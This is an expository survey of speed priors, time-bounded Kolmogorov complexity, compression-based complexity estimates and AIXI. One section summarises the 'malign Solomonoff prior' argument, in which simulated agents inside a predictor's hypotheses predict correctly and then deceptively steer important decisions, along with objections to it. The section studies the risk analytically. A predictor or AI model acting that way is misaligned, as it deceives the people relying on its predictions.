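The bound on extra loss for S_Kt keeps growing slowly as the data get longer, whereas for M the corresponding D never exceeds roughly K(μ) ln 2.

The proof builds a machine that turns coin tosses into samples from μ, much as a decompressor turns a compressed file back into text. On this machine, x has a program of about −log₂ μ(x) bits that runs in polynomial time. S_Kt therefore gives x at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n whose logarithm is of order log n.

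S_Fast counts a program's length twice, so the same argument yields only μ(x)² divided by a polynomial. If the source is deterministic, μ(x) is 1 and the square makes no difference. Suppose the 3,000-bit program for the digits of π needs n² steps to compute n digits. Over the first million digits, M gives the correct digit a probability of ½ or less at most 3,000 times, S_Kt at most 3,040 times, and S_Fast at most 6,040 times.

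When the data are random, the square makes the guarantee useless. For a source that produces 0 with a probability of 70%, −log₂ μ(x) grows by an average of 0.88 per bit of data, and the resulting limit on the loss exceeds the number of predictions. Filan and colleagues suspected that no bound like that of S_Kt holds for S_Fast on such data, but they left the question open, and it still appears to be open. As a rough calculation, if the square also applied to the predictions, S_Fast would give the next 0 a probability of 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, instead of 70%. This error would hurt someone betting on the probabilities, but not someone who only had to name the more likely bit.

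### The price of computing them

S_Kt, the prior with the better guarantee, takes far more computation than S_Fast. FAST can approximate either prior to within any fixed percentage by running enough phases and adding up the weights it finds. After k phases, the weight still missing from S_Fast is at most 2^(−k). For S_Kt the best limit in the 2016 paper is 2/(k+1), because 2^(k+1) programs of k+1 bits might all print x as soon as the machine has read them. The number of phases needed depends on how small the prior's value for x can be. For n-bit strings, the smallest value is about 2^(−2n) for S_Fast and 2^(−n) for S_Kt. Leaving out smaller factors, a 20-bit string takes about 40 phases for S_Fast, or 10^14 steps. For S_Kt it takes more than a million phases, and so more than 2^1,000,000 steps. In general, the method's running time is exponential in n for S_Fast and doubly exponential for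 S_Kt.

Neither S_Kt nor S_Fast can be approximated in polynomial time. The proof adds a time bound to Putnam's diagonal argument. If a program could approximate S_Kt in polynomial time, the sequence that always contradicts S_Kt's predictions could also be computed in polynomial time. S_Kt would then make an error at every bit of that sequence, but the theorem allows only about log n errors on it. The same reasoning applies to S_Fast.

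On data that some program prints in polynomial time, S_Fast takes only polynomial time to compute, while S_Kt still takes exponential time. S_Fast is faster because such data have a fairly high weight, which FAST reaches in few phases. Filan and colleagues also compare their prior, S_Kt, with a 1989 method of Vovk's that does run in polynomial time. Vovk's method guarantees results only for sources within limits on description length and running time that the user must fix in advance, whereas S_Kt doesn't require the user to choose such limits.

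### Computable but perhaps infeasible

The time-limited measure K^t looks much easier to compute, since a brute-force search takes about 2^n · t(n) steps. That is infeasible for a million-bit string, so the question is whether a shortcut exists. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that the answer depends on whether one-way functions exist. A one-way function is quick to compute, but no efficient program can invert it except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the factors. Private-key encryption and digital signatures are possible if and only if one-way functions exist. Most cryptographers believe they do, but nobody has proved it.

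The theorem states that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average. It holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) of at least (1+ε)n, where ε is any positive constant. "Mildly hard" means that for some polynomial q, every efficient algorithm, randomized or not, gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/q(n) of n-bit strings once n is large enough.

To get from hardness to a one-way function, Liu and Pass use a function f that takes a number ℓ and a string slightly longer than n bits. The function runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t(n) steps, then outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Inverting f on the pair (ℓ, z) means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints z within t(n) steps. Anyone who could do this reliably could try ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the first ℓ that worked would be K^t(z). So if K^t is hard to compute, f is hard to invert.

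The other direction uses pseudorandom generators, which exist if one-way functions do. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. Yet the string has a low K^t, because the seed and the generator's code together form a short, fast program for it. An efficient algorithm that computed K^t for every string could therefore distinguish the generator's outputs from coin tosses. An algorithm that is right only on most strings might fail on exactly those outputs, which are rare among all strings. Liu and Pass avoid this problem by constructing a generator that loses so little of the seed's randomness that its outputs cannot all fall among the algorithm's errors.

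Even a trivial approximation of K^t appears hard to improve on efficiently. Answering "n" for every n-bit string is, at a million bits, within about 20 bits of the truth for all but roughly one string in a million. The exceptions are the strings with patterns, which are the ones that matter for a theory of prediction. According to Liu and Pass, an efficient algorithm that did even slightly better could break every one-way function. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) interprets the theorem as a limit on recovering information, in that a string completely determines its own K^t but an efficient procedure cannot reliably extract it.

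The same obstacle applies to prediction. Liu and Pass cite a 1990 result by Russell Impagliazzo and Levin about extrapolation, the task of taking the beginning of a randomized polynomial-time program's output and continuing it with the right probabilities. One-way functions exist if and only if no efficient method can do this for all such programs. If encryption works, short, fast programs can therefore produce data that no efficient predictor can distinguish from noise.

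Time limits also break some of the rules that make K convenient. Under one of them, symmetry of information, describing x and then y given x takes about as many bits as describing y and then x given y. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) cites a proof by Longpré and Mocas that this rule fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist. If f is a one-way function, a short program can quickly compute f(x) from x, but a short program that recovers x from f(x) by trying every possibility would exceed the time limit.

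### Agents inside short programs

Besides computability, another reason to penalize slow programs is the risk of manipulated predictions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that some of the short programs in M simulate whole worlds whose inhabitants might manipulate the predictions. Mark Xu (2020) sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* as follows.

1. Simple rules can generate a large universe, and M does not penalize the time it takes to run one. In some of these universes, agents with aims of their own will evolve.
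2. Agents who find that their physics is simple can infer that their universe has a noticeable weight in M. They can also work out which parts of it a short program would be likely to read out as its prediction.
3. They can simulate other civilizations that use M, write correct predictions into those parts, and so keep their program's weight high.
4. When an important decision depends on M, they can write whatever prediction serves their aims.

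Xu estimates that the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, takes about 4 bytes to specify in a suitable language. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a way of reading cells out. He rounds the total up to 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. The observations behind an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information, so a program that accounts for them is easily long enough to include a universe of agents. The 8-byte figure is the least certain, since nobody has exhibited a small pattern that leads to intelligent life.

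A program that models our own world directly also seems simple. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, explains why the agents might still have an advantage. A direct model must specify where in the universe the data come from. M does not assume that a predictor receives the data, so a sensor on Earth is one of countless possible sources, as is the inside of a star. The agents would simulate only places where someone makes decisions, so their program would not have to specify most of that information separately.

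Xu considers several objections. A program that predicts well and then misleads seems longer than one that only predicts well, but he replies that nobody has to write the switch into the program, because the agents come up with it themselves. Agents with different aims might cancel each other out, though one simple universe could outweigh the rest for any given decision. Computing power used to manipulate strangers is also unavailable for other purposes, and it is unclear whether the agents would find this use worthwhile.

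The agents also cannot see what the machine prints. A monotone machine's output tape is write-only, so nothing inside the simulation depends on the output, and the agents can only guess which part of their world ends up on the tape. Xu's agents therefore send the same message through many simple channels. M's error bound also works against the agents, since each false prediction lowers their program's weight. But the bound does not limit when errors occur, and a single error at the right moment may be enough for the agents' purposes. The bound does not hold at all if the world reacts to M's predictions, because the source of the data is then no longer computable.

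Wyeth, formerly a sceptic, now finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he guesses that M is "probably" not malign in practice. The argument requires the agents' universe to be simple, produce intelligence early, and have enough computing power for many simulations, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes. Moments that are easy to single out as important also become rarer over time, so a user of M who keeps seeing normal physics should gradually lose confidence in the agents' program.

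A time penalty is a weak remedy because speed priors penalize a slow program, such as a simulation of a universe, only by the logarithm of its running time. In S_Kt, a simulation that runs for 2^400 steps gets a penalty equivalent to 400 extra bits of program length, or 50 bytes, which is small next to Xu's megabyte. If a fast model of the same data needs an extra 1,000 bytes of special rules, the slow simulation still has at least 2^7,600 times the fast model's weight in S_Kt. The ratio is even larger in S_Fast, where each bit of program length counts double.

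A hard limit on running time would exclude the simulations. One commenter on Wyeth's essay proposes giving equal weight to all programs up to some length that finish within T steps. The commenter points out that an error bound like M's still holds relative to any predictor within the limits. Another replies that such a limit usually also excludes our own universe as a hypothesis. The surviving programs would be efficient approximations, and the best of them might be a reasoner with aims. The first commenter answers that most of science consists of such approximations.

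*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* debates whether simulated agents could steer a predictor, which would require them to understand it while using less computing power than it does. One side doubts that this is possible. The other replies that problems often have both wasteful and efficient solutions, so a clever program inside a brute-force search could well run faster than the search itself. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* is more hopeful about neural networks and argues that favoring short, fast programs would work against deceptive ones. None of these arguments is backed by a theorem, and the only fairly firm conclusion is that a logarithmic penalty on running time is too small to settle the matter.

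### Charging the agent instead of the hypothesis

A speed prior assigns lower probability to processes that are slow to compute, which is odd if the world contains them. An alternative is to leave the agent's beliefs alone and let computation reduce its utility. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) let the agent choose an algorithm and make its utility depend on both the result and the algorithm's complexity, which can mean running time, memory, size, or even how hard the algorithm is to find. Such an agent can be certain that a slow simulation describes the weather correctly and still use a faster rule of thumb.

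Halpern and colleagues first consider a bet on whether a given number is prime. A correct answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and saying "pass" earns $1. If running time did not reduce the payoff, an exact test would be best. When it does, a quick test that is usually right may be better. Such a test beats passing if it is right more than 50.05% of the time and its running time barely reduces the payoff. The agent does not know beforehand how long an algorithm will take or whether its answer will be correct, so it needs probabilities for both. To assign such probabilities, Halpern and colleagues include "impossible" states, in which a composite number counts as prime. The method therefore still depends on a prior, which now also covers mathematical facts.

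Some apparent biases are reasonable under such a penalty. Suppose an agent must guess a hidden bit from a series of signals, each correct with a probability of 70%. A correct guess earns 1, a wrong guess earns 0, and reading each signal subtracts 0.01 from the payoff. If the agent fixes the number of signals in advance, the best choice is 11, which gives a 92% chance of being right. The agent ignores all later signals, so its guess depends only on its first impressions. Two agents with slightly different starting beliefs can also reach opposite conclusions when offered the same evidence. If the early signals point to 0 and the later ones more strongly to 1, the agent who leaned towards 0 may become confident enough to stop reading, while the other reads on and concludes 1.

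The approach also puts a value on information that changes no relevant belief. Suppose a secret number between 1 and 1,000 is locked in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. The first 20 digits reveal nothing about the secret, so in standard decision theory they are worth nothing to someone who wants to know it. But they cut the number of combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million, so an agent that takes the effort of each attempt into account would pay for them.

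## Compressors and neural networks used to estimate complexity

K^t and the speed priors are computable, but they take far too long to compute for files of practical size. People who need a numerical estimate usually run an ordinary data compressor instead.

### What a compressed file shows

Suppose gzip compresses a file x to 400,000 bits, and a 200,000-bit program can restore x from the compressed file. Together, the restoring program and the compressed file form a program that prints x, so K(x) is at most about 600,000 bits. The same argument works for any lossless compressor. The restoring program is the same for every file, so people who compare files usually leave out its length and use the compressed length as their estimate.

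Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published two closely related compression methods in 1977 and 1978. gzip uses the first. The second, which is easier to follow by hand, cuts a string into phrases, each the shortest stretch not yet on the list of phrases. A new phrase consists of an earlier phrase (or nothing) plus one bit, so the compressor stores only the number of the earlier phrase and the extra bit. The string 0101010101010101 gives seven phrases.

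| Phrase | Stretch of the string | Stored as | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | nothing, then 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | nothing, then 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 01 | phrase 1, then 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 010 | phrase 3, then 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | phrase 2, then 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 101 | phrase 5, then 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 0101 | phrase 4, then 1 | 4 |

The compressed version has 21 bits, five more than the 16-bit original. Even a string of sixteen zeros would take 17 bits, because the method saves space only once the phrases are long. It cuts the first million bits of 0101... into 1,999 phrases, which take about 22,000 bits, while the Python program `print("01"*500000)` produces the same sequence and takes only 144 bits.

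Lempel–Ziv methods exploit repeated stretches, and gzip adds shorter codes for frequent symbols. The binary digits of π appear to contain no more repetition than coin tosses, so these compressors can only compress a million of these digits to about a million bits, although a program of a few thousand bits can print them.

Vitányi defends the use of compressors by assuming that natural files contain no constructs like π and mostly have regularities that a good compressor finds. K is then not much smaller than the compressed length. This assumption seems reasonable for text or DNA, but nobody can check it on a given file. Vitányi also cites Bloem and colleagues (2014), who make the idea precise. If the data come from a source in a specified class, there is a computable estimate of K whose chance of being wrong by more than k bits falls exponentially with k. However, he says they do not supply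 concrete classes to which this result can be applied.

Compressors do poorly on short strings even when the strings' regularities are ordinary. In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran gzip on 8-bit audio cut into pieces of different lengths. It reduced 16-byte pieces to 97% of their size, 128-byte pieces to 62%, and a megabyte to 40%. The audio was equally regular at every length, but a compressor needs some data before it can exploit a pattern. For a 128-byte piece, the 200,000-bit restoring program in the example above would also make up almost all of the bound.

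### Similarity between files

Using compressors to compare files is better justified than using them to measure the complexity of a single file. The exact theory starts from K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input. Two strings are close if each has a short program that produces it from the other. The normalised information distance is the larger of K(x|y) and K(y|x), divided by the larger of K(x) and K(y).

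No program can compute it, so Rudi Cilibrasi and Vitányi put a compressor in the place of K in 2005. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) describes the result, the normalised compression distance, as seminal for machine learning methods based on compression. Let C(x) now stand for the compressed length of x (not for plain complexity), and let xy be the two files joined together. Then

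NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

If x compresses to 1,000 bytes, y to 1,200, and the joined file to 1,300, the distance is (1,300 − 1,000)/1,200 = 0.25. Adding y to x increases the compressed size by only 300 bytes, compared with 1,200 for y alone, so the files have much in common. Unrelated files have a distance near 1.

Fixed overheads distort the distance for short files. gzip adds 18 bytes of header and checksum to every file. If a compressor did nothing except add those 18 bytes, two unrelated random strings of 10 bytes each would have compressed lengths of 28 bytes, and their concatenation would have a compressed length of 38. The distance would be 10/28, or 0.36. The overhead cancels in the numerator but not in the denominator, so the strings look related.

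With long files, the NCD can instead overestimate the distance, because the compressor can miss a connection between the strings that a short program could exploit. Let x be a long random file and y the same file with every bit inverted. A very short program turns one into the other, so the exact distance is close to 0, but a Lempel–Ziv compressor finds no long stretch of x in y, so the NCD is close to 1. gzip also searches only the last 32 kilobytes for repetitions, so the NCD it gives for two identical random files of 100 kilobytes can be about 1.

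### Counting the outputs of small machines

For strings of a dozen bits, where compressors are useless, Hector Zenil and colleagues developed the coding theorem method. It relies on a theorem of Levin's. Let m(x) be the probability that the reference machine prints exactly x and halts when coin tosses supply its program. The shortest program for x alone contributes 2^(−K(x)) to this probability, and Levin proved that all the others together add at most a constant factor. Hence

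K(x) = −log₂ m(x), up to a constant.

The method runs a very large number of Turing machines with a few internal states, all on blank tape, and counts how often they print each string. If one in 1,024 of the machines that halt prints x, the estimated complexity of x is 10 bits. For machines with up to four states, the maximum running time of those that halt is known, so any machine that runs longer will never halt. Vitányi notes that for larger machines the researchers had only heuristics for deciding this.

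He calls this the most popular of the recent proposals, and a problematic one. His main objection is that the constant, which comes from a machine that decodes a complicated code, could outweigh every difference the method reports. He puts the constant at far more than 100 bits, while the estimates are mostly below 20. The experiments also depend on the assumption that their collection of small machines can stand in for an optimal universal machine. As he reads the formula in one of the papers, the probabilities add up to infinity instead of at most 1. He concludes that the approach "is only suggestive and can not be proved correct".

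The case for the method is empirical. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) reports that the method's values agree with those of lossless compressors on strings long enough for both. This agreement makes an arbitrary ranking unlikely, but it does not show how far the two estimates are from K. Vitányi's constant is only an upper bound from a proof, so the true discrepancy may be small, though nobody has shown that it is.

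The block decomposition method extends these estimates to longer strings. It cuts x into blocks, usually of 12 symbols, looks up the estimate k(b) for each different block b, and adds the logarithm of the number of times n(b) that the block occurs:

estimate of K(x) = Σ [k(b) + log₂ n(b)], with the sum over the different blocks b.

A million zeros consist of about 83,333 copies of one block, which adds only 16 bits to that block's own estimate.

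The formula ignores the order of the blocks, so what it counts is not enough to rebuild x. Unlike a compressed length, its result is therefore not an upper bound on K. There are only 4,096 different 12-bit blocks, so even if each had an estimated complexity of 100 bits, the estimate for a million-bit string would stay below 430,000 bits. Nearly all such strings have a complexity close to a million bits.

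Researchers still find the estimate useful as a statistic. *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025) applies it to networks whose weights take only two values, and reports that the estimate tracks training more closely than entropy, the usual statistical measure of disorder. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) uses a related estimate to compare the weights of 100 trained networks with random weights. These results concern the estimates and do not show whether the same holds for K.

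### Planning with a penalty for complexity

The same question arises for an agent whose objective contains K. Stefansson and Johansson (2021), in *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, consider a robot in a known, deterministic world that must choose a sequence of actions a. They define the complexity of a plan as K(a), and ask for the plan that maximises

total reward − β K(a),

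where β sets how much the agent will give up for simplicity. Their theory uses exact K and their simulations use the block decomposition method.

Planning usually relies on dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and at each step adds the immediate reward to the best total available afterwards. This requires a quantity that is a sum of one term per step. Stefansson and Johansson prove that K is not such a sum. Inverting every bit of a sequence of T coin tosses with complexity of at least T gives a second sequence of nearly the same complexity. If K were a sum of one term per step, the complexities of these two sequences would have the same total as those of a sequence of T zeros and a sequence of T ones, because both pairs contain a 0 and a 1 at every step. But the first total is about 2T and the second is only about 2 log₂ T, so they cannot be equal for large T.

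They offer two ways around this. The first, COPS, uses dynamic programming to find all plans with the highest reward, then searches among them by always extending the unfinished plan with the lowest complexity so far. The second, SCAP, divides time into stages and limits the complexity of the actions within each stage, so that dynamic programming works from stage to stage.

In the simulations, the robot moves through a square room and receives a reward of 1 for each step that ends on a goal square. To study the trade-off between reward and complexity, Stefansson and Johansson used SCAP in a room of 60 by 60 squares, with ten stages of 12 steps. They limited the estimated complexity of each stage to 26, 28 or 30 bits.

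At 26 bits, the robot could only repeat a single action throughout a stage. With the goal in a corner, it still arrived, but it sometimes wasted the rest of a stage pushing against a wall, and it took longer from one starting point near the goal than from another farther away. With the goal in the middle of the room, it reached the goal and stopped there from only some starting points. From others it crossed the goal repeatedly without stopping, and from the rest it never got there. At 28 bits, the robot reached the goal from one of these unsuccessful starting points by a long detour along a wall. The route as a whole was not simple, although each stage was. At 30 bits, the robot did almost as well as with no limit.

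Some of the theory survives the switch to an estimate.

| Result | With exact K | With the block decomposition estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity does not split into one term per step | Proved for long plans | Follows for 12-step plans from the simulation |
| A small enough β selects the simplest of the best plans | Proved | Holds, with "simplest" measured by the estimate |
| COPS finds the simplest of the best plans | Proved if extending a plan never lowers its complexity | The condition failed in one of three rooms |
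| SCAP finds the highest reward within the stage limits | Holds, but no program can check the limits | Holds for limits on the estimate |

The first entry in the last column is not in the paper, but the paper's argument also applies to it. The 26-bit limit allowed only plans that repeat one action, so every other 12-step plan has an estimate above 26 bits. The estimates for the two plans that alternate between right and down, one starting with right and the other with down, therefore add up to more than 52 bits. Those for "always right" and "always down" add up to at most 52. Both pairs contain one right and one down at every step, so the two totals would be equal if the estimate were a sum over steps.

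Because COPS did not meet the condition, the search performed poorly. In a room of 20 by 20 squares, it returned eight plans with an estimate of 62.57 before two with 39.75, and it took 16 minutes, longer than in the 60-by-60 room.

The estimate also affects which plan is chosen as the simplest. In a room of 10 by 10 squares, where the shortest route takes 18 moves, the first plan found goes straight to one corner and then turns towards the goal, with an estimate of 47.30. In the 20-by-20 room, where the shortest route takes 38 moves, the first plan found is a zigzag with an estimate of 36.49, while the corner route has an estimate of 92. The larger room appears to have a simpler solution largely because the method divides plans into blocks of 12 moves. The zigzag repeats one block three times, whereas the corner route contains three different blocks, and an 18-move route leaves half a block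 over, which the method counts separately. Stefansson and Johansson discuss this bias and suggest that a method sensitive to regularities in the whole plan might have chosen corner routes in the larger room too.

### Networks as compressors

Neural networks can exploit many more kinds of regularity than a fixed block method. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor that assigns a probability to each next symbol into a compressor. It stores a file in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to the file's symbols. Training a language model to reduce its prediction loss is therefore the same as training it to compress its data.

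The result bounds K only if the network counts as part of the program. A model with a billion weights of 16 bits each adds two gigabytes to every file. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) includes the weights in its comparison and finds that small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, beat standard compressors, while very large ones do worse. In the opposite direction, *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) notes that predictors built from existing compressors are poor compared with language models. It argues that good predictors correspond only to good compressors of a particular kind, which it calls monotone.

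Counting every weight at full price can make a network look far more complex than the function it computes. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, look for a fairer price. Suppose a sender must transmit the labels for a set of inputs that the receiver already has. The sender transmits a model h and then the labels, encoded with that model's predictions. The total length is

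−log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(labels | inputs, h),

where α is a prior over weights that both parties agree on in advance. In the ideal version, the first term would be K(f), the complexity of the function f that the network computes.

Shaw and colleagues prove that for transformers there are priors whose best total length comes within a constant of this ideal, for any data, as the networks grow. The proof sets most of the weights so that the network acts as an interpreter for a Turing machine, whose program is stored in extra tokens before the input. More tokens allow longer programs, and more layers allow longer running times. The prior assigns probability 2^(−|z|) to a network whose program has |z| bits, so describing the network takes as many bits as its program. A second theorem extends the result to a prior built from bell curves, which standard training methods can optimise.

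Both theorems concern the best possible weights. To test whether training finds them, Shaw and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Every network in the table below made no errors on its training data.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Cost of the model in bits | Accuracy on strings unlike those in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction only | not measured | 56.4% |
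| Random | Total description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Total description length | 870 | 100% |

The objective strongly favours the weights set by hand, which describe the task in about 3,000 times fewer bits and also generalise perfectly. Training from a random start did not come close to them. It also failed on a simpler task, where the learned prior collapsed into a single peak instead of the several narrow ones that allow weights to be described in few bits. The measure of complexity identified the right solution here, but the search failed to find it. One or two toy tasks cannot settle how common this is.

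### Asking a model for the program

A more direct way to bound K(x) is to ask a language model for a short program that prints x, then run the program to check. Yoran and colleagues built a test that does this. One of their examples is a sequence of 74 bytes (592 bits) with stretches such as 110, 113, 116 and so on up to 173. gzip cannot shorten the sequence because the numbers rise and seldom repeat. A language model with arithmetic coding needs 416 bits, not counting its weights. A program in a small language designed for such sequences needs 320 bits, 24 of which encode the stretch from 110 to 173.

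The general models in the study did badly. Given 128 bytes of audio, text or DNA, GPT-4o wrote a correct Python program in 36% to 84% of cases, depending on the type of data, and Llama-3.1-405B did so in 7% to 36%. Even after compression with gzip, the correct programs were on average longer than the gzipped data. Yoran and colleagues inspected a sample by hand and found that more than 95% of the correct programs for natural data merely quoted the input. These models date from 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

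Yoran and colleagues also trained a model on a million random programs and their outputs. On new sequences from the same source, it wrote a correct program 92.5% of the time, and those programs took 56% of the space that gzip needed. Part of that advantage comes from the language, because its encoding was designed for the functions that generated the sequences and can represent such programs in few bits. On real data of the same length, the model almost never wrote a correct program.

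A model's failure in such a test proves nothing about K, because the model may have missed a short program. The test also rejects programs that run for more than five seconds, so strictly speaking it bounds a time-limited complexity similar to K^t.

### Training on random programs

The same kind of data can be used to approximate Solomonoff's prior, M, instead of K. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind fed random programs to a universal machine, stopped each one after a fixed number of steps, and trained networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. A network that minimised its loss on unlimited data of this kind would make the same predictions as a version of M restricted to programs within the limits, and raising the limits brings that version closer to M. Much of the computation takes place during training, so the finished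 network can predict without running any programs.

Most programs generated by coin tosses are uninteresting. Grau-Moya and colleagues chose instructions with unequal probabilities, which raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. As with a biased coin, the resulting distribution is still a version of Solomonoff's prior, but for a different reference machine.

Larger networks predicted better, and the largest transformers also did well on tasks outside their training data. On a simpler class of random sources, the large networks matched context tree weighting, an exact optimal method for that class. But the convergence to M assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training finds it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) takes a similar approach with machines that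 print their whole output and halt.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that the preference for simple programs in such experiments comes from the generator of the training data, since the training is ordinary loss minimisation and contains no mixture over programs. This is correct, and it counts against the claim that any large network approximates Solomonoff's prior. It does not count against the claim for networks trained on random programs, because there the generator is meant to supply the prior. Sterkenburg also doubts the broader claim. He discusses experiments in which networks with random weights mostly computed simple functions, a result the experimenters likened to Solomonoff induction. He regards this tendency as one more restrictive inductive bias, and thinks the theory of M is unlikely to explain why it works.

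How much of M's guarantee survives in a network that is only nearly optimal was an open question until Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, gave an answer. Let η be the network's excess loss in bits, averaged over the training distribution and added up over the whole sequence. Exact prediction has a total squared error of order K(μ) on data from a source μ. For the approximate predictor, the bound becomes an error of order

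K(μ) + η · 2^(K(μ)).

Li and Teng show that the second term is unavoidable. For example, suppose a sequence's opening bits have a probability of 2^(−20) under the ideal mixture, and a network predicts perfectly except for the 10,485 bits after that opening, which it guesses at random. The opening almost never appears in training, so these guesses raise the network's average loss by at most 0.01 bits. On the sequence itself, each guess adds ½ to the squared error, for a total of over 5,200.

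Averaged over all sources, the expected squared error exceeds that of the ideal predictor by at most η ln 2 (0.007 in this example) if the test draws its sources with the same probabilities as the training did. A network can therefore nearly match the ideal predictor on average and still fail badly on particular rare sources. The paper is a recent preprint, and Li and Teng state that they developed the proofs with AI tools and then checked and revised them.

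Their theorem also affects the standard reply about reference machines. Suppose training and testing use different machines, and translating between them changes complexities by at most c bits. For exact prediction, this adds an error of order c. For the approximate predictor, the bound also contains a term of order 4^c · η. With c = 10 and η = 0.01, that term is about 10,000, and interpreters between real programming languages are much longer than 10 bits. Li and Teng propose reserving a share of the training data for important sources, which the designer has to identify in advance. If a family of sources makes up a tenth of the training data, the approximation can add only about 10η to the average error on that family, however rare it was before.

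## AIXI and the agents built to approximate it

A predictor such as Solomonoff's prior M has no influence on its data, but an agent's actions affect what it observes next. Marcus Hutter extended M to agents in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every environment that a program can describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under that mixture.

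### From prediction to action

In each cycle t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r_t. In chess, the action is a move, the observation is the opponent's reply, and the reward might be 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. The agent has a lifetime of m cycles and tries to maximize its total reward.

An environment ν gives the probability of a series of percepts for a given series of actions, written ν(e_1…e_m | a_1…a_m). Percepts may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. The actions themselves are inputs and have no probability. AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments that a program can approximate from below, each with the weight 2^(−K(ν)). Their mixture is

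ξ(e_1…e_m | a_1…a_m) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(e_1…e_m | a_1…a_m), with the sum over all such ν.

Write max(a) for the largest value over all actions and Σ(e) for the sum over all percepts. In cycle t, AIXI takes the action that attains the first maximum in

max(a_t) Σ(e_t) … max(a_m) Σ(e_m) (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e_1…e_m | a_1…a_m).

The calculation works backwards from the last cycle. It multiplies the total reward of each possible future by the probability of that future. It then sums over the last percept, to average over what the environment might do, and chooses the last action with the highest expected total reward. It repeats these two steps for each earlier cycle, back to the present. AIXI needs no separate learning rule, because an environment that gave the past percepts a low probability contributes little to the sum.

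Suppose an agent acts for two cycles and pulls one of two levers in each. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.4. There are only two hypotheses about the right lever. A 1-bit program describes an environment in which it always gives 0, and a 2-bit program describes one in which it always gives 1, so the hypotheses have weights ½ and ¼.

| Plan | Total if the right lever pays (weight ¼) | Total if it does not (weight ½) | Weighted total |
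|---|---|---|---|
| Left twice | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Left, then right | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Right, then right again if it paid, otherwise left | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 |

With one cycle left, the agent would pull the left lever, which has a weighted reward of 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the right. With two cycles left, it tries the right lever first, because it can use the result to choose its next action. Exploration therefore follows from the formula without an extra rule. In AIXI itself, the table has infinitely many columns, and no program can compute their weights.

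### What AIXI is guaranteed to achieve

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) show in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* that M's error bound of K(μ) ln 2 also holds for ξ, AIXI's predictor, in any computable environment μ, whatever the agent does. But the bound covers only the percepts that follow the actions actually taken, so it doesn't limit errors about what other actions would have brought.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives an example in which an agent makes far more errors than a predictor. Only one of a large number of actions earns a reward, as with a combination lock. If the code has 20 bits of complexity, a predictor that sees the right code after each guess soon stops making errors, but an agent may need about a million attempts to find it. In general, an agent can make about 2^(K(μ)) errors, compared with about K(μ) for a predictor.

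His other example has two environments. In one, taking action "0" first leads to a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and taking "1" first leads to no reward ever. In the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped. No agent can do well in both, because it has to choose before it has any evidence.

AIXI is therefore optimal only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward over all computable environments under AIXI's weights, though other agents can earn more in some environments. On some reference machines AIXI never comes to act well, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts, so Veness and colleagues overstate when they write that AIXI will quickly learn an accurate model and go on to act optimally. Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment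 and better in at least one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* later showed that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments, so it does not set AIXI apart from other policies.

The lifetime m is also a problem, since designers rarely know it and making it infinite can fail badly. Suppose an agent earns k² days of holiday by working k days in a row, and its only reward is a day of holiday. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, it should work for 100 days and then rest for 10,000. With an unlimited lifetime, another day of work always adds more than one day of holiday, so the agent never stops working and never receives a reward.

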